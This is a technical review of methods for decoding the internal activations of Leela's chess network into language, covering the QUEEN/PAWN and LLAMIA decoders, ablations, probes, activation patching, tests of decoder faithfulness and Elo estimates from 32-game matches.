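| A small probe | The decoder does most of the computation | No | Yes, on three tasks |

Unlike the other tests, the small probe rules out the explanation it targets when it succeeds. If a tiny classifier can extract the answer from the activations, the agent has already done most of the computation needed to produce it.

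The untrained agent has the same architecture as the real one but random weights. Karvonen's Chess-GPT experiments show why it is useful. A probe on Chess-GPT's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 89% accuracy, while a probe on an untrained copy scored 66%. Chance is 50%, so a good part of the signal came from the moves themselves. Comparing the trained model only with chance would overstate what it had learned about playing strength.

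### QUEEN without Leela

Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a text list of the pieces on the board, with entries such as "White King: e1", and kept the question curriculum. They did this with an early version of QUEEN, which had learned from explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol but had not yet gone through its seven rounds of self-improvement. In a separate ablation, they kept Leela but skipped the curriculum. The tactics score is the share of 1,000 puzzles in which the model's first move was not a mistake.

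| Version | Tactics score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.9% | 1782 |
| Board as text, no Leela | 9.7% | 514 (floor) |
| Leela, no curriculum | 1.3% | 514 (floor) |

A model that loses all 32 of its test games gets a rating of 514, so the rating doesn't measure how weak the two reduced versions are or show that they are equally weak.

The drop from 73.9% to 9.7% is strong evidence that QUEEN gets something from Leela that its language model could not get from a list of pieces. It is less clear what that is, because removing Leela also removed the cross-attention bridge and its 470 million trained parameters, so the text version lost capacity as well as information. Sending a plain encoding of the board through the same bridge would separate the effects of these two losses.

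The ablation also measures only how well the models choose moves. Bhaskar and colleagues did not score the text version on the thirteen question types, where the rules determine every answer and Leela's assessment of the position doesn't help. The gap could be far smaller there, so a large effect on tactics may not extend to PAWN's question-answering scores.

The version that scored 1.3% had all of Leela's activations, but it did even worse than the version without Leela because about 8,400 example explanations were not enough to teach the bridge to use them. A low score alone may therefore not show whether a decoder lacks the agent's activations or has not learned to use them.

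QUEEN's recommended moves don't reliably match Leela's choices either. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose Leela's move 46.2% of the time, another of Leela's top five moves 39.1% and something else 14.7%. Bhaskar and colleagues present this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's policy and attach an explanation afterwards. That is reasonable, but the mismatch also makes QUEEN's recommendation a poor guide to what Leela would play.

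### LLAMIA and its text-only twin

Harini and colleagues ran more controls. Their main comparison is with LLAMIA-Verb, which has the same language model, agent, rewards and reinforcement learning as LLAMIA but receives Leela's output only as text. The text lists Leela's top moves with their evaluations, the chances of a win, draw or loss, and principal variations. LLAMIA receives both a text summary and the 32 board tokens.

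The table gives results for the largest models on six tasks. "Position only" is a version trained without Leela. "ChessCLIP" fills the 32 token slots from a separate network that encodes chess positions. "Activations only" is LLAMIA without the text summary.

| Task and measure | Position only | ChessCLIP | LLAMIA-Verb | Activations only | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves of rated amateurs (% matched) | 34 | 39 | 45 | 53 | 53 |
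| Moves in unusual conditions (% matched) | 19 | 28 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| Puzzle difficulty (rank correlation) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Puzzle interest (rank correlation) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Reasons for a move (BLEU-2) | 16.1 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Game commentary (GPT-4o's score, 0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The unusual conditions are grandmaster games, games with little time left and games between players of very different strength. A rank correlation of 1 means the model orders the puzzles correctly, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the correct one. BLEU-2 measures how many words and word pairs a text shares with one a person wrote.

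These figures come from the paper's table of interface controls and, for the version with activations only, from a separate ablation table that agrees with it. For the same full model, the paper's detailed results for individual tasks give 57% instead of 49% for moves in unusual conditions, 50.3 instead of 45.8 for reasons, and 0.67 instead of 0.71 for difficulty. LLAMIA scores well ahead of LLAMIA-Verb in both sets of results. But these discrepancies are larger than the gaps between full LLAMIA and the version with activations only, so those gaps are weak evidence that the two versions differ.

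Harini and colleagues call LLAMIA's lead over its twin the "verbalization debt", meaning the performance lost by passing on the agent's output in words. They report that the gap grows during training and persists with larger language models. On puzzle interest, the smallest LLAMIA, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.38, while the 14-billion-parameter twin scored 0.08.

Board recovery does not obviously explain this lead, because the tasks supply the position as a FEN, so the twin has the board too. The board tokens might still present the board in a more usable form, as a plain list of pieces did for one model on ChessQA. The ChessCLIP version is some evidence against this, since it also receives the board as vectors and gains little from them.

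### Puzzle interest

The largest proportional gain is on puzzle interest, from 0.08 to 0.52. Lichess users vote puzzles up or down, and the model predicts the resulting score. Harini and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the text happens to reveal. A principal variation shows the length of the solution, which is a clue to its difficulty, and Leela's top moves include many that people play. Nothing in the summary indicates whether a solution is surprising or elegant. GPT-5 scored 0.12 without Leela. With Leela as a text tool it scored 0.10, which is not meaningfully better than the twin.

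The experiment tested only one summary of about 150 tokens, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that the signal has no equivalent in text. According to Harini and colleagues, interest depends on how Leela spreads its probabilities over the moves and on how its evaluation changes from one continuation to another. A program could express both in text by listing each legal move with its probability and Leela's evaluation after it, in perhaps a thousand tokens. If a twin given this fuller list still scored near 0.08, that would be much stronger evidence that words lose something important. A score of 0.4 would mean that most of the "debt" came from using a short summary.

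### Do the tokens have to come from Leela?

The ChessCLIP version has as many extra tokens as LLAMIA and the same training, but it scores lower on every task, so the extra tokens alone don't explain LLAMIA's results. Harini and colleagues conclude more broadly that the benefit comes from the agent's internal state and not from just any learned representation of the board. A comparison with one other encoder can't establish that, because ChessCLIP may be a poor encoder. An untrained copy of BT4 would be a closer match, since it would have the same architecture and input as the real agent.

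In the shuffling test, they retrained LLAMIA with some of its 32 tokens swapped for tokens from random other examples.

| Tokens swapped | Puzzle interest | Commentary | Puzzle difficulty | Amateur moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 53% |
| 4 of 32 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 52% |
| 8 of 32 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50% |
| LLAMIA-Verb (no tokens) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 45% |

Scores fall steadily as the noise increases, which is good evidence that the contents of the tokens matter. The paper overstates this as a "collapse" toward LLAMIA-Verb, since the version with eight swapped tokens still scores far higher than LLAMIA-Verb. Raw scores fall most for interest and least for amateur moves, as Harini and colleagues say, but as a share of LLAMIA's lead over LLAMIA-Verb, the loss is about a third on all four tasks (32% for interest and 38% for amateur moves, with some uncertainty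 from rounding). The test therefore doesn't show that interest depends most on the tokens.

The test applies noise to at most a quarter of the 32 tokens, and the model was trained with that noise, so it could have adapted to it. Swapping all 32 tokens for those from another position, in a model that has finished training, would show whether its answers follow the position the activations came from.

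### The small probe that did badly

Harini and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with about 0.7 million parameters directly on BT4's activations, taken from the same layer that LLAMIA uses. The results fit poorly with the view that a decoder simply puts the activations into words.

| Task | Small probe | GPT-5, text only | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur moves | 14% | 28% | 53% |
| Puzzle difficulty | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
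| Puzzle interest | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

GPT-5 had no access to Leela and still beat the probe on all three. Harini and colleagues infer that the layer can't be decoded directly into judgements that depend on people. On this view, Leela supplies a detailed account of the position, and the language model adds information about human players. That is plausible, but then LLAMIA's 0.52 is no evidence that Leela represents how interesting a puzzle is, because the judgement would mostly take place in the bridge and the language model.

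The probe may also be a bad one. Stockfish's first choice matches 39% of the amateurs' moves in the same test, and Leela's would probably match about as many. LLAMIA's bridge learned to predict Leela's move from this same layer in its first training stage, so a competent probe could score well above 14% just by predicting Leela's move. The probe may also have received only one vector for the whole board, as LLAMIA's bridge apparently did. A probe on all 64 square vectors would be a fairer test.

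Until someone runs this test, the results on puzzle interest are hard to interpret. Other decoders have not shown such a large lead over probes. After extra training on narrow tasks, Bauer and colleagues' decoders consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. An independent check of LLAMIA would help, but Bhaskar and colleagues, who wanted to compare it with QUEEN, reported that its models had not yet been released.

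### A minimum set of controls

Neither paper tested an untrained agent or gave a finished decoder the activations of a different position. A paper that claims to read a game-playing network should include at least these five checks, with a separate score for each question type:

1. Replace the activations with their average over many positions. The score that remains is what the decoder can get from the question and from general regularities. This is better than closing PAWN's gates, which would leave a language model that has never learned the answer format and so make the guessing rate look too low.
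2. Supply the activations of a different position and mark the reply against both. In the rook position from earlier, the piece on e1 can move to twelve squares. If the activations come from the same position with a knight on e1, a decoder that uses them should name c2, d3 and f3. For LLAMIA, the FEN and the text summary would have to go, or the model could take the answer from there.
3. Train the same bridge on an untrained copy of the agent, with the same questions and number of steps. If it does equally well on legal moves and checks, those scores are about the board and the bridge. The part of the score that disappears is the part that depends on the agent's training.
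4. Train small probes on the same activations that the bridge receives, for a few questions with a fixed set of answers. Where a probe fails and the decoder succeeds, the paper should not credit the answer to the agent without further evidence.
5. Keep the board the same and change the agent. Fine-tune a copy of Leela until it prefers different moves in some positions, then ask the decoder which move each network prefers. A decoder that only recovers the board will give the same answer for both.

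The first two tests need no further training. The fifth takes the most work, but it is the only one whose answer the decoder can't work out from the board. The decoder might do badly on the fine-tuned copy only because the copy's activations have shifted, so the test should also include ordinary board questions. If the decoder still answers those correctly but reports the old preferred move, it is not reading the preference from the activations.

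## Asking what the agent plans

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. Without search, Leela's BT4 network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, and gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. An engine's principal variation (the line of play it calculates as best) for this position is one move long and ends in mate.

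A decoder trained with this PV as ground truth would learn to say that Leela intends to give mate here, and would be penalized for reporting the pawn capture that Leela would actually play. A faithful decoder should report the agent's mistakes as readily as its good moves, and people trying to find out why an agent goes wrong most need the reports of its mistakes.

The engine is still useful for finding positions where the agent may have erred, though it is not always right when the two disagree. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that its networks, close relatives of Leela's, detect trapped pieces and fortresses (defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break) that traditional engines struggle with. For marking a report of the agent's intentions, it matters only that the engine and the agent differ, whichever has judged the position better.

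### Marking reports against the agent

A test of faithfulness needs three moves for each position: the engine's best move, the agent's most probable move, and the decoder's answer to the question "Which move does the agent prefer?" The table sorts the positions into four cases. Its counts are invented and assume that the agent finds the engine's move in 800 of 1,000 positions.

| Agent's move | Decoder's answer | Positions (invented) | Marked against the engine | Marked against the agent |
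|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's best move | The same move | 760 | Right | Right |
| The engine's best move | Another move | 40 | Wrong | Wrong |
| A mistake | The agent's move | 60 | Wrong | Right |
| A mistake | The engine's move | 140 | Right | Wrong |

This decoder scores 90% against the engine's moves and 82% against the agent's. The second score is still high because the 800 easy positions make up most of the average. In the 200 positions where the agent errs, the decoder names the agent's move only 60 times, or 30%. In the other 140, it describes a good move and wrongly attributes it to the agent. A perfectly faithful decoder would score 100% against the agent but only 80% against the engine, so a ranking by engine score would place it ten points below this one.

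A reader can sometimes detect the problem from published totals alone. Let $a$ be the share of positions in which the agent plays the engine's move, and $s$ the decoder's score against the engine. Even if the decoder is right in every position where the two agree, the rest of its score must come from positions where it gave the engine's move instead of the agent's. The share of such positions is therefore at least

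$$s - a.$$

In the example, this is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so at least 100 answers are unfaithful (the true number is 140). A decoder that scores higher than its agent on the engine's answer key must misreport the agent in some of its answers.

Real decoders will also name moves that neither the agent nor the engine prefers. These should have their own row in the results, because they suggest that the decoder can't read the agent's preference at all, which is a different fault from substituting a better move. The test should also leave out positions where the agent's move is about as good as the engine's, because a decoder that picks between the two at random will look faithful half the time.

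Clear mistakes by a strong agent are hard to find. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on Lichess's mate puzzles, and it was right in 99.6% of 20,000 mates in one but only 70.7% of 5,000 mates in five. The longer puzzles would supply nearly 1,500 errors, but a decoder may be unable to find a mate in five either, so it could pass the test just because it is too weak at chess to work out the right move itself. The 80 or so missed mates in one are more revealing because almost any competent chess model that worked out its own answer would probably name the mate.

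### Getting the agent's own line

The agent's next move is easy to obtain, but a plan also includes later moves. The way to get them with the least compute is to play out the policy. The program plays Leela's most probable move, runs the network on the new position to get the opponent's most probable reply, and so on for as many moves as the question requires.

The resulting line is exactly what Leela would play against itself, but each move comes from a separate pass over a new position. Leela might sacrifice a knight because such sacrifices often work, and find the mate only when it processes the position after the capture. The line would then look like a plan even though the first pass contained no plan. The line also doesn't show how close the alternatives were. If its three moves have probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50%, the whole line has a probability of 15%, and a small change in any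 of the three could produce a different line.

Running Leela's search also produces a preferred line, but it is the full engine's line, and the search can favor a different move than the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek documented this in a study titled *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) and, in a much expanded later version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They collected "forgotten puzzles", which Leela's network solves at some intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. On these puzzles, they ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Using the search's line to label the network's preference would therefore have given the wrong label for nearly every puzzle.

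To find the intermediate solutions, Sandmann and colleagues extended the logit lens, which applies a network's output layers to the activations of an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps, and passed the 64 square vectors to the policy head. This gives a complete policy for every layer. In a tournament of 27,200 games between these policies, the rating rose from 354 for the input to 2,264 for the full network, and 60% of the rise came in the last three layers. The method helps show how a choice forms, but it gives only the next move. The policy head was also trained on the final layer's activations, so an odd move from an early layer may be a decoding error.

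None of these methods tells us which later moves one forward pass represents. For that, researchers have to experiment on the activations.

### Is there a plan to read?

The evidence that Leela's network looks ahead begins with Jenner and colleagues in 2024. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for them. They then kept only the puzzles that the main network solves, which left about 22,500. Keeping only solved puzzles was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the positions where the agent's play differs from the engine's.

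In the earlier puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 is followed by a rook mate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move is best. Then they ran the puzzle again, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. This is called activation patching. If the correct move becomes much less probable, that square's activations held information the network needed.

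Patching the destination square of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, 61 squares remain, and the largest effect among them averaged only 0.55.

They also found a route the information takes. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), an attention head, often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's, which in the example means from h4 to g6. One of its 4,096 attention weights links those two squares. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while zeroing the other 4,095 together reduced them far less. Other heads follow the movements of a single type of piece. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from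 passing on information from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

The last piece of evidence is their probe for the third move, which was 92% accurate. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so the first probe was not computing the move by itself.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to longer lines. The fifth move's destination also affects the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes can recover some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy. These results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first move landed, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves go to different squares, patching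 any single head has little effect.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was roughly undecided between two good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. It also makes it harder to say what Leela "plans", because a decoder could correctly find a rook move to h4 in the activations even if Leela goes on to reject the line containing that move. Cruz found that L12H12 passes information back along the engine's line even in puzzles where Leela chooses something else.

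The opponent's replies are harder to locate. In both studies, patching the second move's destination had no comparable effect when it was a separate square, although Cruz's probes could recover information about it. A decoder that reports "knight to g6, pawn takes, rook mates" may therefore be getting the first and third moves from the activations and inferring the second from the rules.

### The case for heuristics

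These measurements don't prove that Leela calculates, because it may have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a pawn has to capture and a rook can reach h4. A network that only recognised this pattern would still need information from h4, so patching h4 would damage its play, and a probe could predict the rook move. Looking ahead ought to work on unfamiliar boards too, but stored patterns should fail there. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

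Composed chess problems offer a rough test of whether a network calculates ahead, because they look unlike ordinary games. In 1,895 problems where White has a single winning move, Leela's network chose that move slightly more than half the time. Its value output should have been close to certainty if it had found the forced win, but it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the problems it solved, compared with about 30% in those it missed. It also solved long mates more often than short ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were calculating.

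This is decent evidence that Leela finds many first moves without calculating the win that follows. It is weaker evidence against Jenner and colleagues, because they tested only puzzles that a weaker network fails, where a lucky guess is less likely, and they never claimed that Leela looks ahead in every position. The two results are compatible if the network relies mostly on patterns and uses something like look-ahead in sharp tactical positions.

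The dispute limits the wording of a decoder's answer more than its content. Patching can test the claim that "the network represents a rook move to h4, and this affects its choice of knight to g6." But "the network considered the capture and then saw the mate" describes a process that nobody has established.

### Lines that the agent represents but does not play

In forgotten puzzles, the network plays a different move even though its activations contain much of the winning line, which makes the word "plan" even harder to define. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found the same mechanism. Information moves from the third move's destination to the first's, and cutting the one weight in L12H12 does similar damage. Probes recover the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves.

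Sandmann and colleagues trace the failure to a preference for safety in the late layers. They measured how the policy at each layer weighs king safety and threats, then changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. The network's solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same change recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. This is good causal evidence that such a preference contributes to the failure, but they have not worked out how the network implements it. The concepts also come from an old version of Stockfish, so they may not match the network's own.

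In a forgotten puzzle, Leela represents the winning line but doesn't play it. A decoder should therefore include that line when asked which lines Leela represents, but not give it as the answer when asked what Leela will play. The layer the decoder reads also matters. LLAMIA's bridge reads layer 14 of 15, so it may pick up a move that the last layer discards. A question set therefore needs separate questions, with separate answer keys, for the chosen move and the represented lines.

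Lin and colleagues traced a similar case, the missed mate on h7, in more detail. They trained sparse replacements for BT4's layers. Each replacement has 16,384 units, called features, of which only 30 are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "own pawn here" or "squares the opponent's rook defends". They switched features off one at a time to measure how much each contributes to a move's probability.

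The low probability Leela gave to the mate depended on White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability from 28.8% to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there but switching off the feature that detects it had almost the same effect (90.6%). Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn makes White's position look secure and biases the network towards caution. The feature's effect is clear, but the explanation in terms of caution is an interpretation of several smaller effects, some of which were changes in probability of only two or three percentage points.

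They also found that the sets of features that matter for the network's two most probable moves overlapped by only 7% on average (1.6% when the network was confident). In a mate in two with a knight sacrifice on g6, apparently the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, features for a rook attack on h4 were active and fed into the representation of g6. This supports the earlier finding by a different method, but it is a hand-picked example from one network. Some of the tactical features match their descriptions only about 70% of the time.

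Experiments of this kind can also change the agent's preference on an unchanged board without fine-tuning a copy of the agent. Switching off the g2 feature changes Leela's choice from the pawn capture to the mate, and a faithful decoder's answer should change too. Sandmann and colleagues' adjustment at layer 13 would allow the same test on hundreds of puzzles, if the decoder receives activations from after the change.

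### QUEEN's disagreements with Leela

No one has tested a published chess decoder this way. The closest work is by Bhaskar and colleagues, who compared QUEEN's recommended moves with Leela's in 1,000 positions that each had at least five good moves. The moves differed in 53.8% of the positions. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that QUEEN uses Leela's representations to help choose its own move.

QUEEN's training makes this plausible. After the question-answering phase, training does not reward QUEEN for agreeing with Leela. Stockfish filters the explanations for quality, supplies a move when all of QUEEN's candidates are mistakes, and overwrites the numerical evaluation. A model trained this way should drift from its agent wherever the agent and Stockfish differ.

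The same figure is much worse if the goal is to understand Leela, because independent judgement, though useful in a chess coach, is a fault in a tool for reading another network. In 538 of the 1,000 positions, QUEEN's explanation argues for a move that Leela would not choose, so it can't describe Leela's reasons. In the other 462, the moves match, but the reasons may not.

The test can't show how independent QUEEN is of Leela, either. QUEEN matched Leela's move 46.2% of the time, well above the 20% at most expected from picking at random among five or more equally good moves. But strong players share preferences even among nearly equal moves. If Stockfish or another Leela network also matched Leela in about 46% of these positions, QUEEN's agreement would reflect good chess rather than anything specific to the network it reads. Positions where Leela makes a clear mistake would be more informative,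 because QUEEN would have to repeat the mistake or correct it.

QUEEN's task is to recommend the best move, not to report Leela's choice. Bhaskar and colleagues could add "Which move does Leela rank first?" to the question set with almost no extra work, since one pass of the network supplies the answer. If QUEEN then named Leela's move correctly while recommending another, it would be both reporting Leela's choice accurately and choosing its own move independently.

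### Language models that explain their own play

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem persists when the same network both plays and explains. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer Lichess puzzles with only the first move, without writing any reasoning. After the model gave its move, they asked it to justify the choice, and another language model graded the explanation.

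Accuracy on the 100 easiest puzzles rose during training, but the quality of the explanations did not. Llama gave invented and only partly legible reasons, and referred to pieces by their squares instead of their names. gpt-oss-20b's explanations became less and less coherent. Evidently, neither model could describe the computation, even though it happened inside the same network.

Ryd and colleagues acknowledge a serious confound in the chess result. Long training on bare moves damaged the models' ability to talk about chess, and they tended to answer any chess question with a move. A model in that state would explain badly whether or not it had access to its own reasoning. Decoders like PAWN avoid this particular problem because their language model stays frozen and the decoders are trained directly to answer questions.

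Another of their tasks shows that a correct explanation can mislead. The model had to look up two symbols in a table, combine the two numbers by an unstated rule, and look up the result in a second table. In one version the rule was addition, and the trained model often stated it correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training. A decoder's account of a plan should also be compared with what the decoder guesses before training, since "attack the king" will be a reasonable guess in many positions.

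Ryd and colleagues suggest training a model to explain its moves, using a judge that checks each explanation against the board. They point out that this assumes the sensible explanation is also the true one, which is not obvious. Such a judge could reject an explanation that mentions a knight that isn't there. In the position with the missed mate, it would accept any sound argument for capturing on g7, even one that left out the pawn on g2.

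## Training and scoring recommended moves and lines

The engine's answer is a sensible training target for a model that recommends moves, but not for one that reports Leela's intentions. In its last phase of training, QUEEN learned to write explanations with five parts: prose, a best move, a PV, a short list of promising moves and an evaluation. Labels mark the last four parts, so a program can extract the moves and have Stockfish check them, but the prose has no such check.

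### Seed explanations

PAWN, the question-answering model, had not been trained on explanations in this format. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6-Sol (Sol), a frontier model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting to explain 15,000 Lichess positions, 3,750 of them from puzzles. This cost about $650. They kept an explanation only if its recommended move was legal and lowered the expected win rate by at most 10%, according to a Stockfish search of 100,000 positions. That left 8,602 explanations, or 57%.

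Training PAWN on 8,402 of these produced PAWN-1. This phase also updated the language model's weights, at a tenth of the bridge's learning rate. PAWN-1 wrote fluently but still recommended weak moves and some illegal ones. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the teacher's limited strength and the small number of examples.

### The improvement loop

Seven further rounds turned PAWN-1 into PAWN-8, which they renamed QUEEN. Each round has these steps:

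1. Collect about 400,000 positions: 210,000 from human games, 115,000 from puzzles and the rest from 6,250 games between the current model and Stockfish. From the Stockfish games, the program keeps every position where the side to move made a mistake, plus one in eight of the others.
2. Have the model explain a position, called the root, and list three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst one. (The cut-off for this step is a 10% loss in the main text and 5% in the appendix.)
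3. Play each of the three moves and have the model explain the three new positions, called children, from scratch.
4. If the explanation of a child recommends a mistake or an illegal move, or misjudges the position by more than 10% in expected win rate, make that child the new root and return to step 2. The program gives up after five attempts.
5. Cut each child's PV just before its first mistake or illegal move. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then merges the three explanations into one for the root, and a program replaces the numerical evaluation with Stockfish's.
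6. Find the first move at which the merged PV differs from the model's original PV for the root. Keep the merged explanation only if its move there is better, according to Stockfish.
7. Train the model on the explanations that remain, about 150,000 in the first round and usually around 250,000 after that.

Step 4 discards a root and two usable child explanations because the aim is to find positions that the model gets wrong while getting all three children right. In those positions, the children contain information that the model's own explanation of the root lacks.

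### A Bellman update in words

The loop imitates the Bellman update, a standard way of improving estimates of how good each position is. If $V_k(s)$ is the current estimate for position $s$, from the point of view of the player to move, and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, the update for a game like chess is

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big[-V_k(s_a)\big].$$

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved.

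The small tree below starts from an example position that Bhaskar and colleagues use, where White's candidates are a queen move to c2 (Qc2) and pawn moves to a3 and e4. The evaluations are invented.

| White's move | Evaluation of the child, for Black | The same, for White |
|---|---|---|
| Qc2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| a3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| e4 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The largest number in the last column is +0.5, so the root's new value is +0.5 and the best move is Qc2. QUEEN's loop does this step with text. Qwen has to recommend Qc2, put it in front of the PV from the explanation of the position after Qc2, and use the other two explanations to show why a3 and e4 are worse.

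Suppose the model had originally recommended e4. The two PVs differ at the first move, so the program compares Qc2 with e4. If Stockfish evaluates Qc2 at +0.4 and e4 at −0.4, e4 loses 7.4 points of Win% by Lichess's formula. That is too little to count as a mistake, but Qc2 is still better, and the merged explanation goes into the training set. If both PVs had started with Qc2 and the same reply, the program would have compared White's next moves instead. It makes only one comparison per explanation.

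After training, the model should produce the better explanation of the root directly. In the next round, explanations of positions one move earlier can use it, so information about consequences travels back through the tree one half-move per round. QUEEN does not search when it plays.

The numerical update covers every legal move, and repeating it eventually gives exact values in a finite game. QUEEN's version has no such guarantee, because it covers only three moves and the network only approximates its training targets. QUEEN also relies on Stockfish at nearly every step. A useful control would be to train PAWN-1 on the same positions with Stockfish's best moves and PVs, but without merged explanations. Without this control, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from combining explanations rather than from Stockfish's corrections.

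### Elo from 32 games

Bhaskar and colleagues measure playing strength with 32 games, four against each of eight engines. Four are Stockfish, limited to between 10 and 3,000 positions per move, and four are networks from the Leela family. The opponents' ratings run from 1978 to 2865 on a scale anchored to Lichess's.

Under the Elo system, a player rated $R$ should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_o-R)/400}}$$

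points per game against an opponent rated $R_o$, with half a point for a draw. The estimated rating is the value of $R$ at which the expected points add up to the points scored. Working backwards from the published ratings gives the last column of this table.

| Model | Rating | Points out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| PAWN-1 | 1782 | 2.5 |
| PAWN-2 | 2024 | 6.5 |
| PAWN-3 | 2187 | 10 |
| PAWN-4 | 2346 | 13.5 |
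| PAWN-5 | 2539 | 18 |
| PAWN-6 | 2434 | 15.5 |
| PAWN-7 | 2559 | 18.5 |
| PAWN-8 (QUEEN) | 2697 | 22 |

The rise from 2.5 points to 22 is far too large to be luck. The dip at PAWN-6 could easily be chance, because the rating fell by 105 between two rounds and each rating above 2400 has a standard error of roughly 85 if there were no draws. With the same uncertainty, QUEEN's rating could be anywhere from about 2535 to 2860. Bhaskar and colleagues describe its play as typical of a Grandmaster, but that range includes the median ratings of both Grandmasters (2730) and International Masters (2560).

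Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and Sol 2071, both at high reasoning effort. Both trail QUEEN by much more than the uncertainty in the ratings. But Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) points out that QUEEN has Leela's network built in, while the frontier models had no engine. It gives Leela's network alone a rating of 2987, nearly 300 points above QUEEN.

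The only small baseline, C1-4B, lost all 32 games. Tang, Wen and colleagues (*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, 2026) trained it on puzzles rather than full games, so playing full games was a hard test for it.

The frontier baselines may also no longer be the strongest language models. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that a one-time game benchmark can become outdated as models change. QUEEN's lead of about 500 points is over the models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested, and newer models may have narrowed it.

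### First moves and whole lines

The other two engine-based scores use fixed sets of positions. The first-move no-mistake rate is the share of positions in which the recommended move stays under the 10% cut-off for a mistake. The no-mistake rate is the share of PVs in which neither side makes a mistake. Including the opponent's moves is important because a weak line can look convincing if the opponent plays badly in it.

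Bhaskar and colleagues used 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 general positions from human games, and had Stockfish search a million positions for each check. In the table, "rest of line" is the whole-line rate divided by the first-move rate, which shows how often a model that starts with a sound move makes no mistake in the rest of its PV.

| Model | Tactical: first move | Whole line | Rest of line | General: first move | Whole line | Rest of line |
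|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% | 97.1% | 66.6% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% | 89.0% | 63.0% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% | 86.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 67% | 73.6% | 47.1% | 64% |
| C1-4B | 43.2% | – | – | 38.8% | – | – |

QUEEN is clearly best at first moves. Its lead on whole lines is much smaller, and its two-point lead over Gemini on tactics could be due to chance. That lead comes entirely from the first move. Once the first move is sound, Gemini and Sol complete the line without a mistake more often than QUEEN does, by six and four percentage points respectively on tactics. This comparison is a little unfair to QUEEN, because it also found sound first moves in some puzzles that the others got wrong, and those lines are probably harder to complete. Still, Bhaskar and colleagues treat the PV as the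 evidence for the recommended move, and QUEEN has no clear advantage in the PVs it gives.

### Seeds from hand-written evaluation terms

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to do without Sol. Before Stockfish used a neural network to evaluate positions, it added up hand-coded terms such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. These terms can supply reasons as well as scores.

The seeding program builds a small tree of moves for each position, starting with a search three half-moves deep. It includes plausible human errors from Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, so that the explanation can cover tempting moves that should be rejected. For each move it describes, the program calculates how the hand-written terms change and uses templates to describe up to three of the largest changes, such as a knight move leaving the pawn on e4 undefended. The rest of the training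 stayed the same.

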